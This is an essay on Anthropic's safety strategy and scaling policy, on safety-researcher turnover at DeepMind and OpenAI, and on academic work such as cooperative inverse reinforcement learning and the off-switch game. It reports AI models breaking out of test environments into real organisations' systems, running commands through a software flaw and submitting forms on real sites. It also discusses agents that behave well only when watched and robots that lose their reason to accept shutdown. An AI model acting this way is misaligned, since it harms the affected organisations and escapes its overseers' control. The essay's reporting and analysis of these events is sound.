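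Anthropic admitted that safety research of this kind could bring dangerous systems sooner. It said it mostly kept its capabilities research private because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. ChatGPT came out that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March, when it was less of an advance on what the public already had. Richard Ngo, who is otherwise very critical of the company in *What just happened?*, gives it credit for the delay. Anthropic could have had the first famous chatbot, and waiting probably put off the commercial race by some months.

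The founders also hoped to influence other developers by example. Dario Amodei calls this a "race to the top": if a company with better safety practices does well, its rivals have a reason to copy those practices. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, found "Core Views" unpersuasive because it doesn't discuss why other companies would pay attention, or the strong incentives for Anthropic's founders, funders and staff to speed up. The second omission is more serious, because a company must compete successfully to set an example, and competing creates the pressure to be less careful.

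"Core Views" also covers the possibility that nobody can make very advanced AI safe. In that case, Anthropic said, its job would be to collect the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world could stop others from building it.

### Teaching a model to be an assistant

Anthropic's early research shows how hard it is to separate safety from capabilities. In "A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" (December 2021), Amanda Askell and colleagues tried to make a language model helpful, honest and harmless. Their simplest method was to begin the model's input with a long series of conversations in which an assistant behaved well, so the model would continue in the same way. They then trained the model to behave as if these examples were always there. Larger models benefited more from this and lost little or no ability.

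They also compared ways of teaching a model what good behaviour is. When answers were simply right or wrong, training a model to tell them apart worked about as well as training it to imitate good ones. When answers varied in quality, training it to rank them worked much better than imitation, and the advantage often grew with model size. This was a good argument for RLHF, which also starts from people's rankings.

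The researchers wrote that they wanted to "tackle alignment directly". Ngo finds this absurd because they had to invent a general-purpose assistant, the predecessor of a commercial product, before they could make one safer. His description is accurate, but it would have been hard to study how an assistant deceives or harms people without having one.

"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant", published by Yuntao Bai and colleagues in April 2022, describes how they trained the assistant with RLHF. Paid workers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. In others they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which the researchers then trained the model to avoid. The team collected new comparisons and retrained the models about once a week.

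This training made small models worse at standard language tests, but the largest, with 52 billion parameters, did as well as before or better. It also didn't interfere with training a model to write code. These results removed one excuse for leaving out safety training, that it would make a model less capable. The work also showed competitors how to make a better product. The main difficulty was that being helpful conflicted with avoiding harm. A model can avoid all harm by refusing to discuss anything sensitive, and the models often became evasive.

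Bai and colleagues tried to fix this with Constitutional AI, which they published in December 2022. They replaced people's judgements about harm with a short list of written principles, the constitution, and had a model apply them. The method has two stages:

1. A model that has learned only to be helpful answers a harmful request. The researchers ask it to criticise its answer according to one of the principles, for example by identifying anything dangerous or illegal, and then to rewrite it. After several rounds, they train a model on the rewritten answers.
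2. The new model writes pairs of answers, and another model judges which one fits a principle better. These judgements train a reward model, together with people's judgements about helpfulness, and the rest works like ordinary RLHF.

People judged the resulting assistant less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained with RLHF. It was also less evasive and usually explained why it objected to a request. A list of principles is also easier to examine and criticise than the combined effect of tens of thousands of individual choices. But the method also made training cheaper. Anthropic listed it in "Core Views" as an early sign that AI was starting to speed up AI research, because it reduced the need for human feedback.

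Anthropic calls research like this "alignment capabilities", as distinct from alignment science, which tests whether such methods work. It argued that RLHF was safety research because later safety methods built on it. Ngo replies that the promised next step in scalable oversight mostly never arrived. In his view, Anthropic instead handed more and more of the checking to AI systems, until it could no longer reliably tell whether its models were deceiving it. He thinks more highly of the interpretability research under Chris Olah.

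Sam Marks of Anthropic defended the decision to start with RLHF. He argued that if researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they couldn't have known whether the debate itself had helped or just the human judgements that came with it. He accepts that alignment research has made AI more profitable and thinks this is unavoidable, since many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. That is a good defence of the research, but it also means a company can't promise to do a lot of useful alignment work without advancing its products.

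### The responsible scaling policy

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy. It defined AI safety levels, each with tests for dangerous capabilities and required safeguards. Existing chatbots were at level 2. A model that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon, would be at level 3 and would need stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic promised to pause if its models needed stronger safeguards than it had in place, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It also promised to define the tests for each level before training models at the level below.

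*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023) presented the policy to governments and rival developers in Britain that November. OpenAI adopted a similar framework in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. These adoptions are the best evidence for the race to the top, though the British government deserves some credit because it had asked the leading companies to describe such policies before the summit. Paul Christiano, then one of Anthropic's trustees, thought the policy reduced risk by making protective measures urgent and a pause more likely. He also said that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation.

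Anthropic later weakened several of its commitments. In October 2024 it removed the promise to define each level's tests in advance, and acknowledged this only in a later version's change log. In May 2025 it narrowed the security requirement to exclude theft by employees who already had access to systems that process the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). About a week later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 protections.

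Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic now relies more on published safety plans and on risk reports, which it issues every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

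The condition about a lead follows from the founders' original argument that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones will reach the frontier first. But this was also true in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. The pledge was valuable because it would bind the company when it had strong reasons not to stop, and Anthropic dropped it as competition intensified. Other developers had copied the policy, but not enough for Anthropic to feel safe keeping its strictest promise.

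### Reaching the frontier

Some early supporters believed that Anthropic would stay slightly behind the leaders. Dustin Moskovitz, who invested in its first round, thought it had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern came away from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022 thinking that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones. Employees have since said that this was a priority at the time but never a commitment. "Core Views" promises only to be thoughtful about demonstrating new capabilities, which is weaker than the policy Moskovitz thought Anthropic had.

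Whatever Amodei said in private, Anthropic did not stay behind its competitors for long. In April 2023, a month after "Core Views", TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had told investors it planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the most powerful existing AI. In March 2024 Anthropic said Claude 3 Opus outperformed its peers on most of the common tests. By November 2026, according to its *Announcements*, it was promoting two new versions of Claude, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, as better than anything before them at coding, finance and science. Ngo complains that Amodei never stated his earlier intention publicly, so nobody could hold him to it or ask why he had changed his mind.

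Anthropic's revenue has grown very quickly. Reuters, citing a single unnamed source, reported in August 2026 that annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, so in a growing company it is much higher than actual sales. A headline in NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* gives actual sales of $16 billion for the first half of the year and a net loss of $80.7 billion. The two revenue figures are compatible if sales rose steeply from month to month. A loss five times as large as sales probably includes large accounting charges as well as operating costs.

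The cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's models can both help and harm. Anthropic (2026) said in its Public Benefit Report that defenders had used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software before attackers could exploit them. In July, the company disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

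### The critics and an insider

By 2025 some people in the AI safety movement had concluded that Anthropic was doing more harm than good. They argued that its founders had helped start the AI race by scaling GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, then sped it up by founding a competitor, and that no later good deed could make up for the lost time. They considered being less reckless than OpenAI a very low standard. They also said Anthropic preferred to campaign about risks it could deal with cheaply, such as chatbots giving advice on biological weapons, and said little about dangers that would cost it business. They pointed to its 2024 partnership with Amazon and the data company Palantir to supply Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies. Anthropic's later dispute with the Pentagon is evidence against this last charge, and even Ngo counts its stand against the Trump administration as one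 of the few times people in the field have defied the powerful.

Other critics think outsiders shouldn't trust the company unless its governance becomes much stronger. They cite SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans. Anthropic opposed the first version. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible for catastrophes instead of enforcing standards beforehand, and argued that nobody yet knew the best practices. It said its own scaling policy had turned out to be ambiguous the first time it was applied to a product. After legislators accepted most of its requests, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not formally endorse it. The governor vetoed the bill. Anthropic's uncertainty about best practices was reasonable, but it is in tension with promoting its own policy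 as a model for others.

Anthropic also asked some departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. When Oliver Habryka revealed this in July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would not enforce them, and that some of the agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them. Neel Nanda, a former employee, replied that his had very explicitly forbidden him from mentioning it.

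Marks gave a more favourable picture of the company in his exchange with Ngo. He has found Anthropic's leaders generally reasonable and responsive to good arguments when safety staff ask for things, though he added that if they have fooled him, they would probably fool a newcomer too. He is an employee, but much of what he said would not help the company recruit. He thinks people who want to improve the world are very unlikely to do the most good by speeding up the AI developer they prefer, and that independent evaluators, government institutes and developers' safety teams are substantially better choices. Anthropic already has many capabilities researchers who care about safety, so he thinks one more would have little influence.

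Marks tests his own work by asking whether he would be glad for every developer to know about it. If so, he is probably not just helping Anthropic win. He admits he publishes less than he used to. Some of his unpublished work is too dull or too specific to Anthropic's systems. Publishing some of the rest would also make rivals' models more valuable, and he would have to argue for it with colleagues who care more about winning. He compared people in his position to engineers who make weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing that this also helps their army fight. Ngo liked the comparison and said such engineers would have trouble publishing too.

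### Slowing down while going public

Critics had complained that Anthropic never said what evidence would make it sound the alarm. In July 2025 Amodei still saw "absolutely no evidence" that developers would be unable to control the technology. On 12 September 2026, after the break-ins by AI models that summer, he published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This looks like the race to the top working as the founders had hoped, although so far the companies have mostly made promises.

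On 9 October Anthropic reported more misbehaviour by Claude in tests and internal use. For example, Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and had submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some cases involved American government sites. Anthropic said the cases had minimal effects and were much less serious than the incidents it had disclosed in July and September.

A month later Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and on 19 November its shares began trading at a valuation of $2.01 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026). The valuation later settled at around $1.3 trillion.

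On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Financial Times, *Anthropic delays next model launch to improve safety*, 2026). The delay applies to pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve its alignment methods and protect its models from theft, and might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Dima (2026) reported in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* that Anthropic had moved more than 100 employees to security, compliance and safeguards.

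According to HotNews.ro's *Anthropic amână lansarea noilor modele AI pentru măsuri de siguranță suplimentară*, Amodei also proposed that developers wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to build its successor. Without a wait, each generation of AI could speed up the next with little chance for people to check it. He thought the wait might have to get longer as models improve, according to Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки*, and he wanted governments to restrict training or release when a model's abilities get ahead of its safeguards. This goes well beyond what Anthropic had supported in California two years earlier.

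A six-week delay is a real sacrifice if, as Amodei estimates, only a few months separate the leading American companies. Investors didn't seem to mind, and HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reported that the shares rose 8% that day. But the delay doesn't replace the pledge Anthropic dropped in February. Under the 2023 policy, outsiders knew roughly what should trigger a pause and could object if Anthropic didn't pause. Now Anthropic's leaders decide when to slow down and when they have done enough, so it matters a great deal who can overrule them.

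### Who controls the company

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh its mission and the people it affects against shareholders' profits. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used the sale of Twitter to illustrate the difference in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). When Elon Musk offered far more for Twitter than it was worth, its directors had a duty to sell even if they thought he was the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation would have more freedom to refuse. But experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society.

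The company's main safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees own no Anthropic stock and can appoint and remove a majority of the board. The trustees can't dismiss Amodei themselves, but they can choose directors who might. In 2025 critics objected that the trust had used this power to appoint technology executives with no known expertise in AI safety, such as Reed Hastings of Netflix.

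In the autumn of 2026, before going public, Anthropic created a special share that gives its founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. DT Next's *Corporate experiment* quotes Jesse Fried of Harvard, who says the changes "watered down" the trust's authority, because a committee the founders control can help to overrule one of the trust's four board appointments. He doesn't think they fundamentally alter how the company is governed. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, expects the company to put safety ahead of making money. If he is right, the founders' control could protect safety from impatient investors, though it would give little protection against the founders' own mistakes.

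All seven founders remain, and each has one vote on how to use the special share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The seven do not include Benjamin Mann. Dario Amodei is chief executive, and Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. Kaplan (2023) gave his title as chief science officer in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*. Olah is known for leading interpretability research and Jack Clark for running policy. McCandlish has served as chief technology officer. Tom Brown, who led the engineering of GPT-3, is the seventh.

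Five of the seven founders took up AI safety between 2015 and 2019, so this cohort now holds most of the founders' votes in one of the world's most valuable companies. Each founder has between 241 and 246 million shares, worth about $24 billion at the price on the day of the delay. They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which would still leave each with nearly $5 billion in stock and a strong personal interest in Anthropic's growth.

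## Did safety researchers stay longer at DeepMind than at OpenAI?

Safety researchers probably did stay longer at DeepMind. At least seven of the eight people who wrote an early DeepMind safety paper were still at the company two years later, while OpenAI had lost at least four of the eight who wrote a similar paper. These groups are too small to prove much, and three of those four left within weeks of one another, around the time of the split that produced Anthropic. But OpenAI lost many more safety researchers in 2024, and there is no record of departures on that scale from DeepMind's safety teams.

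### Three closed lists

The DeepMind list consists of the eight people who wrote *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, November 2017). All eight worked at DeepMind, though Tom Everitt also listed an Australian university as an affiliation. *AI Safety Gridworlds* presents a set of very simple simulated worlds for testing whether a learning agent behaves safely. In each world the agent collects a reward, but the researchers also score it with a second measure that it can't see. In some worlds the two measures differ, so an agent can earn a high reward while doing something its designers didn't want, such as behaving well only when a supervisor is present. In others the measures agree, and the agent must keep behaving safely when conditions change. Two of the best learning algorithms of the time failed to solve the problems satisfactorily.

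For OpenAI, the nearest equivalent is the September 2019 paper that trained GPT-2 on human feedback. It also has eight authors: Daniel Ziegler, Nisan Stiennon, Jeff Wu, Tom Brown, Alec Radford, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving. A second list is the seven-person Reflection team of late 2020. Three of its members, including Christiano, had left by August 2022, according to *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*. The two OpenAI lists overlap, so they are not independent evidence.

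| List | Still there after two years | After five years | On the latest information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind, Gridworlds authors (November 2017) | 7 or 8 of 8 | 4 to 7 of 8 | 3 to 6 of 8 |
| OpenAI, human feedback authors (September 2019) | 2 to 4 of 8 | 1 or 2 of 8 | 0 or 1 of 8 |
| OpenAI, Reflection team (late 2020) | 4 of 7, after 20 months | 0 to 3 of 7 | 0 to 3 of 7 |

The ranges allow for people whose later careers are unclear. At DeepMind, these are Miljan Martic, Andrew Lefrancq and Laurent Orseau, although Martic co-wrote a DeepMind paper in 2020 and Orseau co-wrote one in 2023. At OpenAI, the main uncertainty is when Ziegler and Stiennon left. Wu left in the summer of 2024 and Radford at the end of that year.

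On the reading of the table least favourable to DeepMind, 11 of the 16 authors stayed for two years, seven of them at DeepMind. If the employer made no difference and those 11 were scattered at random over the two lists, DeepMind would get seven or more of them about one time in seven, which is too often to rule out luck. On the latest figures, the least favourable reading is three people still at DeepMind and one still at OpenAI, and chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. Luck is a much less likely explanation on the more favourable readings.

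Even these calculations wrongly assume that people decide independently whether to leave. Amodei, Brown and Christiano all left OpenAI around the turn of 2021, two of them for the same new company. This one set of departures accounts for much of the difference between the labs after two years.

The lists also differ in ways unrelated to how each company treated its staff. Shane Legg, a Gridworlds author, co-founded DeepMind, and founders have more reason to stay than employees. Radford was never mainly a safety researcher, but he stayed at OpenAI longer than most of his co-authors. Leaving both men out would remove one long stay from each list, so the comparison would change very little.

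### DeepMind's stayers and leavers

Legg has been at DeepMind since it opened in 2010. Observer's *Google DeepMind's 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026) says he is chief AGI scientist and leads the company's technical AGI safety teams. Two of his co-authors, Everitt and Krakovna, were still on the safety staff when they last described their jobs in public. Everitt posted about the role of causal reasoning in AI agents in June 2025 (Everitt, 2025). *Victoria Krakovna*, a profile that cites a May 2025 paper, says she studies whether models scheme against their developers, partly by setting traps for the models. In 2017 she was testing whether agents in toy worlds would cheat when unobserved, so she has worked on closely related problems at DeepMind for at least eight years.

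Jan Leike left DeepMind for OpenAI in 2021. Pedro Ortega, who had led DeepMind's safety analysis team, became vice-president of research at Kosen Labs and then founded Daios AI.

The 2017 list leaves out people who joined later and have since left. Richard Ngo arrived in 2018, left in 2020 and joined OpenAI the following year. Irving arrived in 2019 and has also left. A team list from 2019 would include both, and DeepMind's retention would look somewhat worse.

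Researchers on DeepMind's safety team were not always satisfied there. Ngo recalls in *What just happened?* that he got little done in 2019, and he now thinks this was because he felt alienated from the work. Leike found little support at DeepMind for his belief that larger networks would soon lead to AGI, whereas OpenAI's leaders already took the idea seriously.

### OpenAI's departures came in waves

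Irving's move to DeepMind in October 2019 was an isolated case. The first wave of departures from OpenAI came around the turn of 2021, when Amodei left with the future founders of Anthropic and Christiano went to work independently. Four members of the Reflection team were still at OpenAI in August 2022, so the alignment team survived this wave. But some researchers stayed at OpenAI and left safety research. By 2022 most of the interpretability researchers who had stayed after Chris Olah left were working on other subjects.

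Leike took over OpenAI's alignment team in 2021. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, became more interested in alignment, and by August 2022 he was spending half his time on it. In July 2023 OpenAI put both in charge of a new Superalignment team, which would work out how to align systems more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then.

The team lasted less than a year. In November 2023 Sutskever helped OpenAI's board fire Sam Altman, but pressure from investors and employees brought Altman back within days, and Sutskever lost his board seat. He and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike complained publicly that safety at OpenAI had "taken a back seat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024)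 reported that he then joined Anthropic.

John Schulman took over the alignment work after Leike left, then went to Anthropic himself three months later. He had joined OpenAI straight from his doctorate at Berkeley and stayed almost nine years. He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on research, and that he was confident OpenAI would do well without him. Unlike Leike, he did not publicly criticize the company when he left. He moved to Thinking Machines Lab after about six months at Anthropic, so his departure from OpenAI is hard to read as a simple preference for Anthropic.

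Christiano, Leike and Schulman had each led OpenAI's alignment work, and all three had left the company by August 2024. Legg stayed at DeepMind throughout that period.

It is harder to establish how many less prominent people left. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI until he resigned in the spring of 2024, estimated that August that about half of the staff working on AGI safety had gone, leaving 16 of about 30. He thought people had given up individually rather than acting together. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) repeated the estimate in October as half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff", which sounds broader than the group Kokotajlo had counted. He meant people working on the long-term dangers of very powerful AI, and OpenAI had a separate group for product safety.

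His estimate is the best available figure for the second wave, but it comes from one critic of the company, who left before some of the others did. It also can't be compared with the table, because it covers a whole staff at one moment, including people who began working on safety long after 2019, while the table follows named individuals over years.

Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years there. He was a policy researcher outside the cohort, but he had led the AGI Readiness team, which advised OpenAI and others on preparing for AGI. OpenAI disbanded that team too and moved its staff elsewhere. Brundage wanted fewer constraints on his work and wrote that OpenAI had increasingly limited what he could say in published research.

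### Another team closes in 2026

OpenAI set up a mission alignment team in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam, who belongs to the cohort because he worked on safe exploration at the company in the late 2010s. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed that the company had broken up the team, moved its seven employees to other groups and made Achiam "chief futurist". *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026) reported the change on 12 February.

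OpenAI described the team as a support function that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission, according to the newsletter Data Phoenix. Despite its name, it was not a successor to Superalignment. OpenAI probably lost little or no technical safety research by closing it, but the closure left a long-serving safety researcher with a new title and no team.

Achiam has since left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed him on 14 August among several recent departures from safety work, but didn't give his exact departure date. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams and studied GPT-3's biases in 2020, both left in July. The head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year. The teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation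 while the company dealt with the discovery that those models had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems.

One unnamed source told Axios that people saw the departures as an overdue clearing out of weak leaders. The source was talking about executives in general, and those who left that same month included the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer. The safety departures that summer were not necessarily all protests.

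### Comparing safety staff with everybody else

OpenAI loses people of all kinds, not only safety researchers. By August 2024 only 3 of its 11 founders remained. Of four top executives photographed together in March 2023, two had left by September 2024, one was on leave and only Altman was still working there (Fortune, 2024). In April 2026 three more executives, none of whom ran a safety team, announced that they were leaving (Fortune, 2026). They included the head of the company's video app and the vice-president in charge of its science work.

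Safety researchers may therefore have left OpenAI at a high rate mainly because turnover was high across the company. Testing this would require turnover figures for OpenAI's other researchers over the same years, which the company hasn't published. Executive departures are a poor substitute because journalists notice them much more easily. But losing nearly half of a specialised staff within a few months would be highly unusual in most organisations, even fast-growing ones.

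DeepMind may not stay this stable. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis stopped running the company and became its chairman, and other well-known staff left to launch a start-up. Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026) described a string of prominent departures in the preceding months. If safety researchers leave too, the gap in the table could close quickly.

### Why OpenAI lost more of them

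Disputes with the leadership best explain when safety researchers left OpenAI. They left in bursts, one after the quarrels of 2020 and another in the months after Altman survived the attempt to fire him. Pay, location and employment contracts affect people all the time, so on their own they should produce steadier departures. Some who left in the second burst also gave disputes with the leadership as their reason. Murati often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial side, Meyer reported, and staff had only nine days to test GPT-4o for safety before its launch.

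DeepMind's safety researchers had complaints too, so discontent can't be the whole explanation. The former communications employee said that DeepMind had told researchers to dismiss talk of extinction, which would be a stricter limit on speech than the one Brundage complained about at OpenAI. There is no sign that this limit caused a wave of resignations. One possible reason is that the policy improved, which gave researchers grounds to wait. OpenAI's researchers saw a promise of computing power go unmet and then saw the board lose its confrontation with Altman. Some of them may have cared more about conditions getting worse than about how bad they were.

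Rival employers made leaving easier. Leike and Schulman could leave OpenAI for Anthropic without moving to another city or giving up work on the largest models. In London, someone who wanted to study AGI safety at a company had hardly any alternative to DeepMind in the late 2010s. The British government's institute became another option when it opened in 2023, and Irving joined it. But moves to Anthropic can't explain the early losses from the Reflection team, because none of the team's seven members was there in August 2022.

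Non-compete clauses may also have kept people at DeepMind. California refuses to enforce most of them, so an OpenAI researcher can usually start at a competitor straight away. English courts enforce reasonable ones, and in April 2025 the press reported that DeepMind was holding some of its British staff to paid non-competes of up to a year. That is a long time to be away from a fast-changing field, so such clauses could discourage some people from leaving at all. If they merely delayed moves, they could account for only about a year of the difference. Leike and Ngo both went from DeepMind to OpenAI, so whatever terms they had did not stop them.

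Pay explains less of the difference, because OpenAI's shares rose enormously in value, which gave its staff a strong reason to stay. Until May 2024 the company also threatened, in its exit papers, to take back vested shares from anyone who would not promise never to criticise it. Kokotajlo refused to sign. People who left for Anthropic could expect valuable shares there, but people who left for independent work gave up a great deal of money. One researcher outside the companies, commenting on Ngo's post, estimated that he could earn ten times his income by taking a capabilities job.

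Many of those who left OpenAI in 2024 had not been there long. Leike and Kokotajlo had both joined after the 2020 split, and new employees tend to leave more readily than people who have worked somewhere for ten years. DeepMind's safety staff, with their less conventional backgrounds, may have had fewer offers from elsewhere. Both factors would widen the gap in retention even if the two companies treated their staff equally well, but neither explains why so many people left OpenAI in the same few months.

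The difference probably has several of these causes. Disputes gave OpenAI's safety researchers a reason to leave, and a good alternative nearby made leaving easier. DeepMind's researchers had milder reasons to leave and fewer places to go.

### Whether staying brings influence

How long researchers stayed with an employer can be a misleading measure of whether they stayed in AI safety. Leike has changed companies twice since 2017, so he would count as a loss to both DeepMind and OpenAI, but he has worked on alignment at all three companies. The interpretability researchers who stayed at OpenAI but switched to other work would count as retained.

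Staying at a lab doesn't guarantee authority there. When Ngo arrived at DeepMind in 2018, Hassabis held almost all the executive power and Legg seemed somewhat sidelined. Legg had managed to set up the safety team, but also the team trying to build AGI, so his long stay contributed to capabilities research too.

Legg is more prominent now. In September 2026 he launched the DeepMind Institute, which studies how society should handle AGI, and warned that AI must not outpace safety controls, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He still gives even odds of "minimal" AGI by 2028. When asked about Amodei's proposal to slow the release of the most powerful models, he called it "interesting directionally" and "worth considering", which is friendly but commits DeepMind to nothing. He might well speak this carefully in public whether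 or not he has real influence over the company.

The better evidence that staying works comes from mundane internal changes. For example, a staff campaign loosened DeepMind's policy on talking about extinction, and nobody outside the company could have run it. Brundage made a similar point when he left OpenAI, saying that people should still work there, provided they took seriously how much their words and actions would shape its culture.

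However, Ngo argues that working inside a company changes what people are willing to say. He recently came across an old post criticising the alignment community's silence about AI companies and found that he had strongly downvoted it when it appeared. He thinks he was afraid of alienating OpenAI, and he admits that prestige was a large part of why he joined. He also notes that no Anthropic employee has publicly resigned over the company's decision to start pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. All seven of Anthropic's founders are still there, which is perfect retention by the table's measure. To Ngo, the lack of resignations suggests that people have got used to things they would once have objected to. It could equally mean that they agree with the strategy, and retention figures don't show which is true.

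Leaving can also bring influence. Ngo considers Kokotajlo one of the few clear examples of integrity in the field because he stood up to OpenAI. A commenter replied that Kokotajlo had this influence only because he had joined OpenAI. If he had been more far-sighted and refused the job, the commenter argued, he would have had no dramatic exit or insider's authority, and hardly anyone would have heard of him.

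A researcher can resign in protest only once, and the company then loses someone who knows how it works. When OpenAI's models broke into outside systems in July 2026, the three people who had led its alignment work up to 2024 all worked elsewhere. Nobody knows whether they would have prevented the break-ins had they stayed. DeepMind still had researchers who had been studying since 2017 how agents cheat on their tests.

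## Who took university posts, and what came of them?

Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), joined the Berkeley faculty in 2019. Over the next few years Jaime Fisac became a professor at Princeton, Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT, Aditi Raghunathan at Carnegie Mellon and David Krueger at Cambridge. Krueger moved to the University of Montreal in 2024. All five were graduate students for at least part of 2015–2019 and fit the cohort, though Raghunathan fits it loosely. She worked on making models robust, which *Concrete Problems* lists as a safety problem but which many researchers study for other reasons.

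A professor can spend years on a question that no company needs answered, but almost no university can afford to train a model like GPT-3.

### A robot that doesn't know what you want

Hadfield-Menell's best-known research began while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, works out someone's goals by watching what they do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this into a game for two players in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a hidden quantity θ (theta) that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. Both players try to maximise

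E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ) ]

where s_t is the state of the world at step t, a_t^H and a_t^R are the human's and the robot's actions, R is the reward, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Since the robot gets the human's reward, it has a reason to find out what θ is, and the human has a reason to help it.

Stuart Russell, Hadfield-Menell's supervisor, gives a small example in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Harriet values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

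Suppose θ is 0.52, so Harriet slightly prefers paperclips. If she ignored the robot, she would make two, worth 1.04 to her, instead of one of each, worth 1. But the robot would take this as a strong preference and make 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.52, or about 47.8. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, for a total value of 51. She gives up 0.04 on her own turn to avoid misleading the robot. Making two paperclips is better only if 92θ is more than 51, so θ must be above about 0.55. If she makes one of each, a robot that knows this can infer that θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

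Harriet is teaching, whereas older methods assumed that the person being watched was just getting on with the task. But the game takes a lot of computation to solve, because the robot has to consider every possible rule for how Harriet's action might depend on θ. With 5 actions and 10 possible values of θ, there are 5^10 such rules, nearly 10 million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) showed that, because the human already knows θ, a computer can work out her best action for each value separately. This makes the calculation exponentially smaller without making the answer worse. The researchers could now solve larger games, and teaching appeared in those too. Fisac, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and the Berkeley professor Anca Dragan were among the co-authors.

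The same Berkeley group used the idea to study when a robot would let someone switch it off. Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the human to decide, and the human stops only bad plans, the average is 6. So the robot should wait, because the human knows whether the plan is good and the robot doesn't. If the human makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, waiting is still worth 5. If the error rate is above 40%, the robot does better by going ahead regardless.

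This is an elegant reason for a machine to accept correction, but it is fragile. A robot that has become certain about θ gains nothing by waiting, even if it is wrong. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that mistakes in the robot's initial assumptions can remove its reason to obey. The theory also assumes that people know what they want. According to *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021), the original work concentrated on a human and a robot taking turns to demonstrate and perform a task, whereas good partners often need to do completely different things.

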